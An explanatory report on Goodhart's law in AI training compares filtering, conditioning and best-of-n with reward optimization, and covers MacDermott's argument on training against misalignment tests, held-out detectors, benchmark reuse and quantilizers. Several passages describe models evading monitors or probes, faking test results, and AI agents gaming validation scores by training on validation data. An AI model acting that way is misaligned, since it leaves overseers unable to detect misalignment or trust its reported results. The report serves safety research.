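# Goodhart's law when a safety signal is imitated or conditioned on, compared with when it is maximized

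## What is a flawed safety score, and in what ways can training use it?

Goodhart's law is an adage usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who put forward an early version in a 1975 article on monetary policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. A student's marks normally rise with the student's knowledge, but if the stakes are high enough, the student may cheat and get higher marks without knowing more.

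Goodhart's law matters to developers of AI language models because they cannot compute most of what they want from a model. No program can check whether a piece of text harms nobody, so developers compute a score that usually goes along with harmlessness and use it to guide training. This report calls what developers want the *target* and the score that stands in for it the *proxy*, although the law itself uses "target" for the number people chase. Training can use a proxy to discard data, to label data, to choose examples for a model to copy, or as a reward for the model to maximize. Read literally, the law applies equally to all four uses. Whether it should apply to a particular use depends on how that use works.

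### A toxicity classifier and its two errors

A toxicity classifier gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that a reader would find the text abusive. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Subtracting the toxicity score from one gives a safety score, where higher is better. The safety score is a proxy for the target, which is text that harms nobody.

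Such classifiers miss veiled insults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful comments in Civil Comments, a collection of human-written comments whose hate is mostly explicit. It missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated collection in which the hateful statements demean a group without using slurs. Part of the ToxiGen miss rate is due to the auditors' choice of cut-off, since Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements and a stricter setting would have caught more of the hateful ones. But Perspective was also worse at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones on ToxiGen. Given one of each at random, it scored the hateful text as more toxic 83% of the time, compared with 97% on Civil Comments.

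Toxicity classifiers also flag harmless dialect. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on comments released by Jigsaw, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.279 and 0.148, respectively. An earlier model had assigned the dialects, and Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless without having anyone check them, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in toxicity. Better evidence about the cause comes from a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, summarized in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). Models trained on standard hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as others. When the researchers told human annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators became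 less likely to call it offensive. At least part of the error was therefore already in the training labels.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors occur because classifiers respond to vocabulary and surface form instead of what a message does. They present this as an inference, and the two errors are best documented in different populations. If they are right, this matters for training, because an optimizer could learn nothing from random errors but could learn to produce a whole style of insult that the classifier passes.

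Newer and more specialized filters have the same problem. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters for training data, including a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. Their two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure does not generalize to the whole web. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated severe. The audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, with typical false alarms including safety data sheets and source code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on context. Classifiers usually receive only the text, so some error is probably permanent.

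### How a language model learns

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and repeatedly adjust its weights (internal numbers) to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. This procedure doesn't distinguish good text from bad, so a kind of text that makes up 2% of the corpus will make up about 2% of what a well-fitted model generates, if the prompt doesn't make that kind of text more or less likely.

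*Fine-tuning* usually repeats the same computation on a much smaller set of chosen text, such as example answers to users' questions. Both stages are imitation, because the model learns to reproduce the text it is given.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates an output, a program gives that output a number called the reward, and the update makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. This does not require a text to copy. When nobody can write the reward as a formula, developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to supply it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which annotators pick the better of two answers to a prompt and the reward model learns to score the picked answer higher. OpenAI explicitly treats its reward models as proxies for questions that take a person careful work to settle, such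 as how helpful a response is.

Reward models can have the dialect error too. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them and found that agreement with human preferences fell by 4 percentage points on average when the texts were machine-translated into African American Language. All 17 also scored the mainstream versions of the answers higher than the translations. On pairs of texts written by people, only 6 of the 17 scored the mainstream text higher, so the size and even the direction of this bias depend on the test material.

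### Five uses of one score

| Use | What the developers compute | When | Does the proxy score the model's own outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | A score for each document, then a cut at a threshold | Once, before training | No |
| Control token | A score for each document, which becomes a label in the text | Once, before training | No |
| Choice of examples to imitate | A score for each candidate answer, to find the ones worth keeping | Before fine-tuning | Only if the model wrote the candidates |
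| Best-of-n | A score for each of n outputs, to find the highest | At each request, after training | Yes, but the weights stay as they are |
| Reward | A score for each output, which enters the weight update | Throughout training | Yes, and the weights change in response |

Filtering is the oldest and simplest use of a safety score. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes models trained on versions of C4, a large web corpus, that had been filtered by Perspective score. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored each document with two classifiers and kept the less safe of the two scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. After filtering, the score plays no further part in training. Veiled insults that scored as safe stay in the corpus at whatever rate web users wrote them, and harmless tweets are removed if they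 are in a dialect that the classifier wrongly flags.

With control tokens, developers don't have to remove any documents. They put a label such as "good" or "bad" before each document according to its score, train on everything by ordinary next-token prediction, and put "good" before the prompt when they want output. Korbak and colleagues compared this method, called *conditional training*, with several other pretraining objectives in 2023. The model learns to imitate the documents the classifier scored as good, including those with veiled insults. Maini and colleagues use a variant in which a warning tag appears at random points inside unsafe documents. During generation, their search procedure repeatedly drops the half of the candidate continuations after which the model gives the tag the highest probability. This selection uses the model's learned prediction of the classifier's verdict,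 without running the classifier itself.

To choose examples for imitation, developers might collect ten answers to each prompt, score them, and fine-tune on the highest-scoring one. The answers can come from people, another model, or the model being trained. In every case, the training update uses only the text of the chosen answer, not its score.

Best-of-n applies the score when the model is used, by drawing n outputs and returning the one with the highest score. The 2021 detoxification work used a similar method, which generated up to a fixed number of samples, stopped early if one had a toxicity below 0.01, and otherwise returned the least toxic. It selected samples with a separate classifier so that Perspective could be used to evaluate them afterwards. This was a sensible precaution, because a score that has been used to choose outputs is poor evidence of their quality.

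When the score is used as a reward, the model generates text, the classifier scores it, and training updates the weights, so the next batch of text comes from the changed model. If a turn of phrase earns a high score for the wrong reason, the update makes it more common, which gives the next update more instances to reinforce. This does not always cause harm. In 19.3% of their experiments in small simulated environments, Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall as optimization pressure on an imperfect proxy increased.

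Real systems combine these uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers filtered the pretraining data, trained a separate safety model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then used further training to pass that model's behaviour on to the final model. So when a finished model misbehaves in a way its classifiers do not catch, the fault could have arisen at more than one stage.

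### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimization that causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They separate four mechanisms, which look like this for the toxicity classifier:

- *Regressional*: among the documents with the very best safety scores, some owe their place to lucky wording, so the group is less harmless than its scores suggest.
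- *Extremal*: the best scores of all go to text in a language the classifier hardly saw in training, where a threat and a recipe score alike.
- *Causal*: a developer replaces every swear word in an abusive thread with asterisks, and the score improves while the abuse stays.
- *Adversarial*: forum users who know about the filter veil their insults so that their posts get through.

Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model starts with someone who picks a threshold and admits only the cases that score above it, which is how a data filter works. This selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects require an intervention, in which someone changes the cases instead of choosing among them, and adversarial effects require a second party with its own goals.

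In their model of the regressional case, the proxy equals the target plus random noise. If the target and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread, a document's expected harmlessness is half its score. A document that scores two units above average is, on average, one unit above average in harmlessness. Selecting documents by score cannot avoid this discount. But higher-scoring documents are still more harmless on average, and the one-half ratio holds after selection as it did before, so it is fair to doubt that the relationship between score and harmlessness has collapsed at all.

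### KL divergence

To compare a filter with a reward, one needs a common measure of how far each has moved things. The usual choice is the *KL divergence*. For a starting distribution P and a new distribution Q over the same possible texts x,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln( Q(x) / P(x) ).

To estimate the KL divergence, we draw many texts from the new distribution, calculate how many times more likely each one is now than it was before, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. The unit is the *nat*, and zero nats means that the distribution hasn't changed.

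Suppose a filter keeps the top fraction q of a distribution. The surviving texts keep their relative frequencies, but their probabilities must again add up to one, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is therefore 1/q for every text that can still occur, its logarithm is −ln q, and the average of a constant is that constant:

KL = −ln q.

Keeping the top 25% of outputs moves the distribution by 1.39 nats, and keeping the top 5% moves it by 3.0. For best-of-n, the distance is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n if no two outputs tie, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. This distance grows so slowly that OpenAI calculates best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically moved that far before results on the target began to fall.

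KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved, but not in which direction. A filter that kept an arbitrary quarter of the corpus, for example by the last digits of a serial number, would also produce a KL of 1.39 nats. Two procedures with the same KL can therefore carry very different risks.

### Adversarial pressure

What KL leaves out is whether the proxy still means what it used to mean. *Adversarial pressure* is pressure that makes bad outputs more common at a given proxy score than they were in the starting distribution. In symbols, it is present when, for some score s,

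P_new(bad | score = s) > P_start(bad | score = s).

Suppose 1,000 documents have a safety score of 0.95, and 20 of them contain a veiled insult. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 keeps all 1,000, so the rate of insults at that score is 2% both before and after filtering. Suppose the same score is instead used as a reward to train a model that starts out rather insulting. At the end of training, 200 of every 1,000 outputs that score 0.95 might contain veiled insults. The classifier still gives any particular text the same score, but training has changed which texts the model produces.

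That outcome is not certain. A kind remark can also score 0.95, so the reward gives the insult no advantage. Training pushes the model toward veiled insults if veiling an insult is a smaller change than dropping it, or if a second objective, such as a reward for being funny, favours insults that get past the classifier. The definition does not require an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. The developer with the asterisks raises the share of abuse among high-scoring text without any hostile intent, and the forum users raise it before anyone has trained a model.

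Adversarial pressure on a score is a different problem from inaccuracy. The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* was right about severity in fewer than 3% of the audited cases. A filter built on it would discard a lot of harmless text, but it would not make the remaining text any worse at a given score. A classifier that errs on only one text in a thousand could still be under heavy adversarial pressure if a model came to specialize in the kind of text it gets wrong. Inaccuracy can also do serious harm, for example to speakers of a dialect that a filter deletes. But developers can measure it by having people read a sample of the scored text, and the measurement stays valid as long as they only filter. Under adversarial pressure, the model stops producing the kind of text on which the error rate was measured, so developers have to read new samples.

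## Why might selecting what passes a test be safer than training to pass it?

Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that checking a model with a misalignment test is very different from training the model to pass that test. His example is about whole models instead of single texts. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later essay on the same dispute, summarizes it. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

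Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend even when nobody is checking. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to evade, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

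Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, trains a model with each, throws away any model that fails the test, and stops at the first pass. Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and 9 from each group pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs 5.6 training runs on average to get a model that passes.

Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Nearly every model will then pass. A bad idea still produces a misaligned model, but the penalty changes the model just enough that the test misses the misalignment, so the chance of alignment stays near 10%. The 50% chance under selection follows from Bayes' rule, whereas MacDermott presented the 10% as a judgement about where gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting its weights in small steps, would end up. If that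 judgement is right, training against the test raises the share of passing models that are misaligned from 50% to about 90%, because it puts adversarial pressure on the test.

MacDermott also gives an everyday example. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and each tests people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds" into French. Alice asks strangers until one succeeds, and that person probably speaks French. Bob first puts up a poster announcing the question, and the next passer-by gets the answer from ChatGPT.

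### A factor that depends only on the score

The same reasoning works for any score, not only pass or fail. Let P(x) be the starting probability of an output x, and s(x) its score. Suppose a method multiplies each probability by a factor w that depends on the score alone, then rescales so that the total is one:

Q(x) = P(x) · w(s(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ P(x) · w(s(x)).

Take all the outputs with one particular score t that can still occur. Each of them has had its probability multiplied by the same number, w(t)/Z. The bad share of these outputs is

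Q(bad | t) = [w(t)/Z · P(bad and t)] / [w(t)/Z · P(t)] = P(bad | t).

The multiplier cancels, so the mix of good and bad at each score stays the same. The proof holds for any definition of "bad", so it also covers errors that nobody has noticed.

A data filter meets the condition, with w equal to 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Ideal conditioning, which samples from the starting distribution restricted to high-scoring outputs, has the same formula. MacDermott's resampling also meets the condition, with trained models in place of texts. Best-of-n meets it too, since an output's chance of outscoring the other n − 1 samples depends only on its own score. For a filter, the result holds exactly for the surviving documents, but it holds for a model trained on them only to the extent that the model fits them well.

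Gradient training on the score need not meet the condition. Each weight influences many outputs, so an update that makes one high-scoring text more likely also makes whatever the network produces by similar means more likely, and two texts with the same score can gain by different amounts. In the earlier example, veiled insults grow from 20 to 200 of every 1,000 outputs that score 0.95. For that to happen, training must have multiplied the probability of the insults by a factor about 12 times as large as the factor for harmless texts with the same score, whereas a filter always multiplies both by the same factor.

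Even with equal multipliers, selection can still produce an extremal Goodhart effect if the highest-scoring texts are unusually harmful. Quantilizers are proposed systems meant to reduce this risk by sampling from the top fraction of a trusted distribution instead of taking its maximum. But a developer who only selects can check a sample of the scored texts for this problem beforehand.

### When resampling stops helping

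The 50% depends on the numbers in the example. MacDermott agreed that real base rates may be lower and real tests worse. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. Adding tests can help, but only if their errors are independent.

The example also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. In practice the same community comes up with all of them, and most involve training similar networks on similar data. Alignment may be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who resamples without limit will eventually get a pass either way. If no idea works, that pass is always false, so the final model is aligned 10% of the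 time, no better than with the penalty.

| Assumptions | Chance that the first model to pass is aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% of ideas work, independently; MacDermott's test | 50% |
| The same, with two tests that err independently | 90% |
| 1% of ideas work; MacDermott's test | 8% |
| 1% of ideas work; aligned models twice as likely to pass | 2% |
| Even odds that 20% of ideas work or that none do; MacDermott's test | 35% |
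| Either all ideas work (10% chance) or none do; MacDermott's test | 10% |

Correlation also means that the number of failures matters. In the all-or-nothing case, the chance of alignment is 50% after a pass on the first attempt, 10% after a pass on the second, and about 1% after a pass on the third. A developer who reports only the final pass leaves out the most important evidence. MacDermott answered that resampling matters only if some but not all ideas work, and that a few ideas would probably fail even when alignment is easy. That seems right, but nobody knows whether the real list of ideas includes both some that work and some that fail.

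### Training on the test can raise the base rate

A reply to MacDermott starts from the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

Both terms on the right depend on how the developer trained the model. Training on the test pushes the ratio towards 1, at which point the test is uninformative. But it may also raise the odds before the test, if the pressure to pass makes some models aligned that would otherwise have been misaligned. With MacDermott's numbers, training on the test is the better choice if it raises the share of aligned models above 50%, even if every model then passes.

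The reply suggests that this could happen early in training, when a model may be too weak to fool a test that a stronger one could fool easily. If a model's values become fixed early, rewarding it for passing while it is still weak could produce a model that stays aligned as it gets more capable. Testing only at the end would miss this opportunity, and by then the model might be able to fake its answers.

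The reply also disputes how much follows from passing and failing misaligned models being close together, because gradient descent responds to the whole training objective. If the rest of the objective scores the failing version ten units higher, a one-unit penalty for failing the test will hardly matter. But if the rest scores both versions equally, the same penalty could turn the model into one that passes the test but is still misaligned.

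A company that can afford only one large run, and will deploy the model regardless of the test result, gets no benefit from a filter. For that company, any increase in the base rate is a gain.

The reply is correct that Bayes' rule does not favour selection in general, but it has a practical weakness. After training on the test, a developer needs some other test to learn whether the share of aligned models rose to 60% or stayed at 10%, since nearly every model passes the original test in both cases.

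### Keeping one detector out of training

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues that training against a detector is not uniquely bad, because all model training optimizes a proxy for good behaviour. By convention, developers train on a model's outputs, avoid training on its chain of thought, and mostly avoid training on its internal activations. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to draw the line there and wants experiments to determine where it should be.

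Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the best-known warning on the other side. Yudkowsky writes that when developers optimize against a detector of unaligned thoughts, they partially optimize for more aligned thoughts and partially for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes ..." This is compatible with Nanda's point, since every reward is a proxy and optimizing any proxy can have both effects. MacDermott and the reply differ on the proportion of the two effects, which Yudkowsky doesn't specify.

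Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, gave a better reason for the convention. Developers need a detector held out of training. If they train on outputs, they can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. But when bad behaviour disappears after training on the activations, the model may have learned to hide it there, and developers have no deeper level left to check.

Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that one may keep working after another has broken. One such tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate, for example, whether the model is lying. Nanda guesses that after training a model against a frozen probe, developers could probably train a new probe that works. Retraining the probe every hundred steps worries him more, because the model might end up with activations that no probe can read. He also doubts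 that interpretability is ready to be the final check, since he does not yet trust any lie detector.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that a held-out detector is less useful the more its failures overlap with those of the detector used in training. Suppose MacDermott's developer has trained on one test, so that every model passes it but only 10% are aligned. If a second test has the same accuracy and unrelated errors, the chance that a model passing it is aligned goes back up to 50%. If the second test has the same blind spots as the first, every model passes it and the chance stays at 10%. Developers could measure some of this directly by using a detector as a filter in one run and as a penalty in another, then comparing what a different detector finds in each.

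### Reusing one test across many runs

Developers usually choose their next idea based on how earlier models scored, rather than drawing blindly from a fixed list, so over many runs the test begins to influence which ideas they try. Statisticians know this problem from *holdout sets*, data kept out of training and used only to measure the result.

If a developer fixes a model before testing it on 10,000 holdout examples, the chance that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than 2 percentage points is at most 0.07%. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how feedback from the holdout set weakens this guarantee. A series of k yes-or-no answers can lead the developer to any of up to 2^k different models, so the chance of a misleading result can grow by a factor of up to 2^k. Ten answers raise the bound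 from 0.07% to 69%, which is too high to be useful. Allowing an error of 3 points instead of 2 lowers it to about 0.003%, so a few bits of feedback do little harm if the developer can accept a slightly less precise measurement.

MacDermott's procedure reveals much less than it would if all 2^k histories were possible. Because the developer stops at the first pass, a twentieth run can only follow nineteen failures. Twenty runs therefore multiply the risk by at most 20, rather than by 2^20, or about a million. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout set until it has given a fixed number of yeses.

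They also show how badly selection can go wrong without such limits. They generated random data with coin-flip labels, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. A simulated analyst looked at 10,000 attributes, kept those that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training set and the holdout set, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, which is 26 standard errors above the 50% expected of a classifier chosen without the holdout data. The analyst used only selection, not gradients, but the luck in thousands of small selections added up.

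Ordinary research seems to do much less damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for almost ten years. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but overfitting to the old test sets does not seem to explain the drop. If it did, later models should have improved less on the new sets than on the old ones. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test set went with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed.

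Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, but they could not rule out overfitting that affected every model equally. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of the images. Correcting it left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained, so less of the drop could be due to overfitting.

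*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares selecting models on a test with training on it, using 36,000 models trained on five image and language tasks. Models trained directly on the test data got between 98.9% and 100% of it right. Using the test data only to pick the best of 30 random training configurations raised average scores by 0.1 to 2.8 points over picking on separate validation data. One model that gained little this way, a small network for a toy digit task, went from 54.0% to 55.3%, but it reached 100% when trained on the test data. Random search is a weak way to exploit a test, though, and a method that learned from earlier scores might gain more.

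AI agents learn from earlier scores. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus improve models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds. The agents saw only a validation score after each round, and results on hidden data improved about as much as that score. Telling the agents only whether the score had improved did not make the final models worse. The researchers then gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Several of these tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, so access to the data was not the only change.

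Bertran and colleagues explain the difference by description length. A fresh agent could usually match the honest results from a 32-token summary of the strategy, and a summary that short cannot carry much information about particular validation examples. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*: the models researchers submit make mostly the same predictions, so there are fewer truly different candidates than submissions.

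Both explanations could fail if developers get richer feedback or have a reason to game the test. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks. They generated thousands of random programs, each of which sent every prompt to one of two models, and combined the programs by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the combined program came first on the reused test but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. When the leaderboard showed results by task for every program that no earlier one had beaten on every task, this happened in 95% of trials. The attack was deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development comes close to it. But safety testing usually involves several criteria, so experience with single-score benchmarks may be too reassuring.

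Commercial incentives can have a similar effect without any attack. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good, the best score among them will be about two standard errors too high by luck alone, an error that a fresh test would remove.

Selecting what passes a test would not remove a detector's blind spot, and in this respect alignment tests differ from benchmarks. New images expose a model that has overfitted to the accidents of one ImageNet sample, but a misaligned model that evades a lie detector will evade it on new questions too. If developers keep refining whichever idea came closest to passing, they may be moving towards misaligned models that the detector cannot catch, and the ImageNet results are no evidence against that. Limiting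 the feedback to a few bits slows such a search, but only a detector with different blind spots can show whether it has produced such models.

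## How much can go wrong when a model only conditions on a high score?

Keeping only high-scoring outputs leaves the share of bad outputs at each score unchanged. It can still raise the overall share of bad outputs if the highest scores were already the least reliable. Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs are bad and the proxy happens to give them the highest scores. Out of a million outputs, 1,000 are bad. They make up 1% of the top tenth, 10% of the top hundredth, and all of the top thousandth. This happens even though nobody has searched for flaws in the proxy and the model has not adapted to it.

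Best-of-n has the same risk, because it returns a bad output whenever it draws one. The chance of drawing one is 1% with 10 draws, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and are measured in standard deviations from the average. An output's value is its score, minus 100 points if the output is bad.

| Outputs kept | Share that are bad | Average score | Average value |
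|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0 | −0.1 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 2.7 | −7.3 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 3.4 | −96.6 |

Keeping the top tenth is better than not selecting, but keeping the top hundredth is much worse. Past the top tenth, making the cutoff ten times stricter raises the average score by less than one point but multiplies the hidden harm by ten.

### Quantilizers and their bound

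Jessica Taylor analysed this kind of selection in 2015 using a *q-quantilizer*, which samples at random from the top fraction q of a starting distribution, ranked by the proxy. Taylor considered AI systems that choose actions, where the starting distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. At q = 1 a quantilizer imitates the starting distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions in that distribution.

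Let c(x) be the hidden cost of an output x, meaning any harm that the proxy misses. It can be zero but not negative. Like a data filter, a quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as before, so an output's new probability Q(x) is at most P(x)/q. Therefore

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ Σ P(x) · c(x) / q = E_P[c] / q.

If a model keeps only the top-scoring fraction q of the starting distribution, the expected hidden harm is at most the starting distribution's expected harm divided by q. That is at most 10 times as much harm for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%, according to MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2015).

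The example with 0.1% bad outputs reaches this bound exactly, because the quantilizer keeps all the bad outputs. Most proxies should do better. If the bad outputs were spread evenly over all scores, selection would leave their share at 0.1%, and if the proxy usually scored them low, selection would remove most of them.

Taylor also proved that a q-quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score of any method that guarantees the hidden cost will grow by a factor of at most 1/q, wherever that cost lies. A developer who doesn't know where it lies must allow for all of it being on a single output, so no output may become more than 1/q times as likely as before. A q-quantilizer raises the best-scoring outputs to that limit, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to one. The guarantee may still be too weak to be useful. A developer who knows something about the errors can also do better,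 for instance by removing a known type of bad output before selecting.

A quantilizer should be less selective when errors are more common. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied an agent that explores a set of states, some of which give a false reward, and then settles in a random state whose observed reward is above a threshold. The threshold that gives the best guarantee is one minus the square root of the fraction of false states, so it is 0.9 if 1% of the states are false and 0.8 if 4% are. An agent that always chose the highest observed reward could end up in a false state every time.

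The bound also weakens when a system selects repeatedly. MIRI warned that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system makes two decisions and keeps the top eighth of its options each time, it can make a harmful pair of choices 64 times as likely as it would be without selection. Choosing once from the top eighth of all pairs would limit the increase to 8 times. A system that kept the better half of its options at each of 20 steps could make one particular sequence about a million times as likely. Selecting among pieces of an answer as a language model writes them can therefore weaken the bound more than selecting among whole answers.

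### Normally distributed errors

The bound covers the worst possible errors. Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case is much kinder: the proxy U equals the target V plus an independent error X, and both are normally distributed. Independence means that knowing how good an output is says nothing about its error. If the error averages zero, the expected target value at a given proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

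When V and X have equal variances, they have the same distribution, so by symmetry each accounts for half of their sum on average. With this proxy, the average target value keeps rising however tight the selection. Keeping the top 10% gives an average score of 2.5 and an average target value of 1.2, in standard deviations of the target, and keeping the top 0.1% gives 4.8 and 2.4.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* that even here, the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers goes to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. They roughly estimate that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the target stays useful until a developer keeps fewer than about one output in 50 billion.

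### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the target is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy measures it perfectly except that a glitch adds ten points to one output in 10,000, regardless of quality.

| Lowest score accepted | Selected outputs with the glitch | Average target value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
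| 3 | 7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Outputs that are truly five standard deviations above average are so rare that glitches outnumber them by hundreds to one. The outputs selected by a threshold of five are therefore about as good as random ones. Raising the threshold to 12 brings the benefit back in this example, because even an output with the glitch would have to be good to reach it. But if glitches can be arbitrarily large and their frequency falls slowly enough with size, raising the threshold never brings the benefit back.

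A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a 2023 essay by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains why this matters when a score is the sum of real quality and error. With a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values above four standard deviations are also above five. Further increases in one component become steadily less likely, so a high score most likely combines real quality and error. With heavy tails, a high score usually comes from one extreme component and one ordinary one. If extreme errors are more likely than extreme quality, selecting for a high score selects almost entirely for error.

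In a follow-up, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved when the gain disappears completely:

lim (t → ∞) E[V | V + X ≥ t] = E[V].

The theorem requires the error to be independent of the target and heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than defined above. The target needs a finite average, and very good outputs must be sufficiently rarer than very large errors. They also proved that the average target value grows without limit as the threshold rises if the error is independent, its tail falls faster than any exponential, and the target has no upper limit.

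Converting an unbounded score to a scale from 0 to 1 would not protect a filter from heavy-tailed errors. The outputs stay in the same order, so the top 1% is unchanged.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that selecting for a high score works less well when errors are heavy-tailed than when they are normal. They assume a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error that follows a power law, so its probability density falls as a fixed power of its size. As selection tightens, the average target value rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to its starting value. Along the way, the correlation between proxy and target among the selected outputs becomes negative and can fall to about −0.5.

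The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. Suppose the density of errors falls as the fifth power and the score threshold is 4. An output with a target value of 1 needs an error of at least 3, and errors above 3 average 4, so its average score when it passes is 5. An output with a target value of 0 needs an error of at least 4, and errors above 4 average 5.33, so its average score when it passes is 5.33, higher than that of the better output.

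El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for this case. If the correlation between proxy and target is 0.9, a developer should keep at least about the top half of outputs. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend heavily on the assumptions, and they are so strict partly because the target in this case cannot go above 1. In another of their examples, the target also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error, and selection starts to do harm only when it keeps about one output in four million. If the target has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the highest scores.

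### Errors that depend on quality

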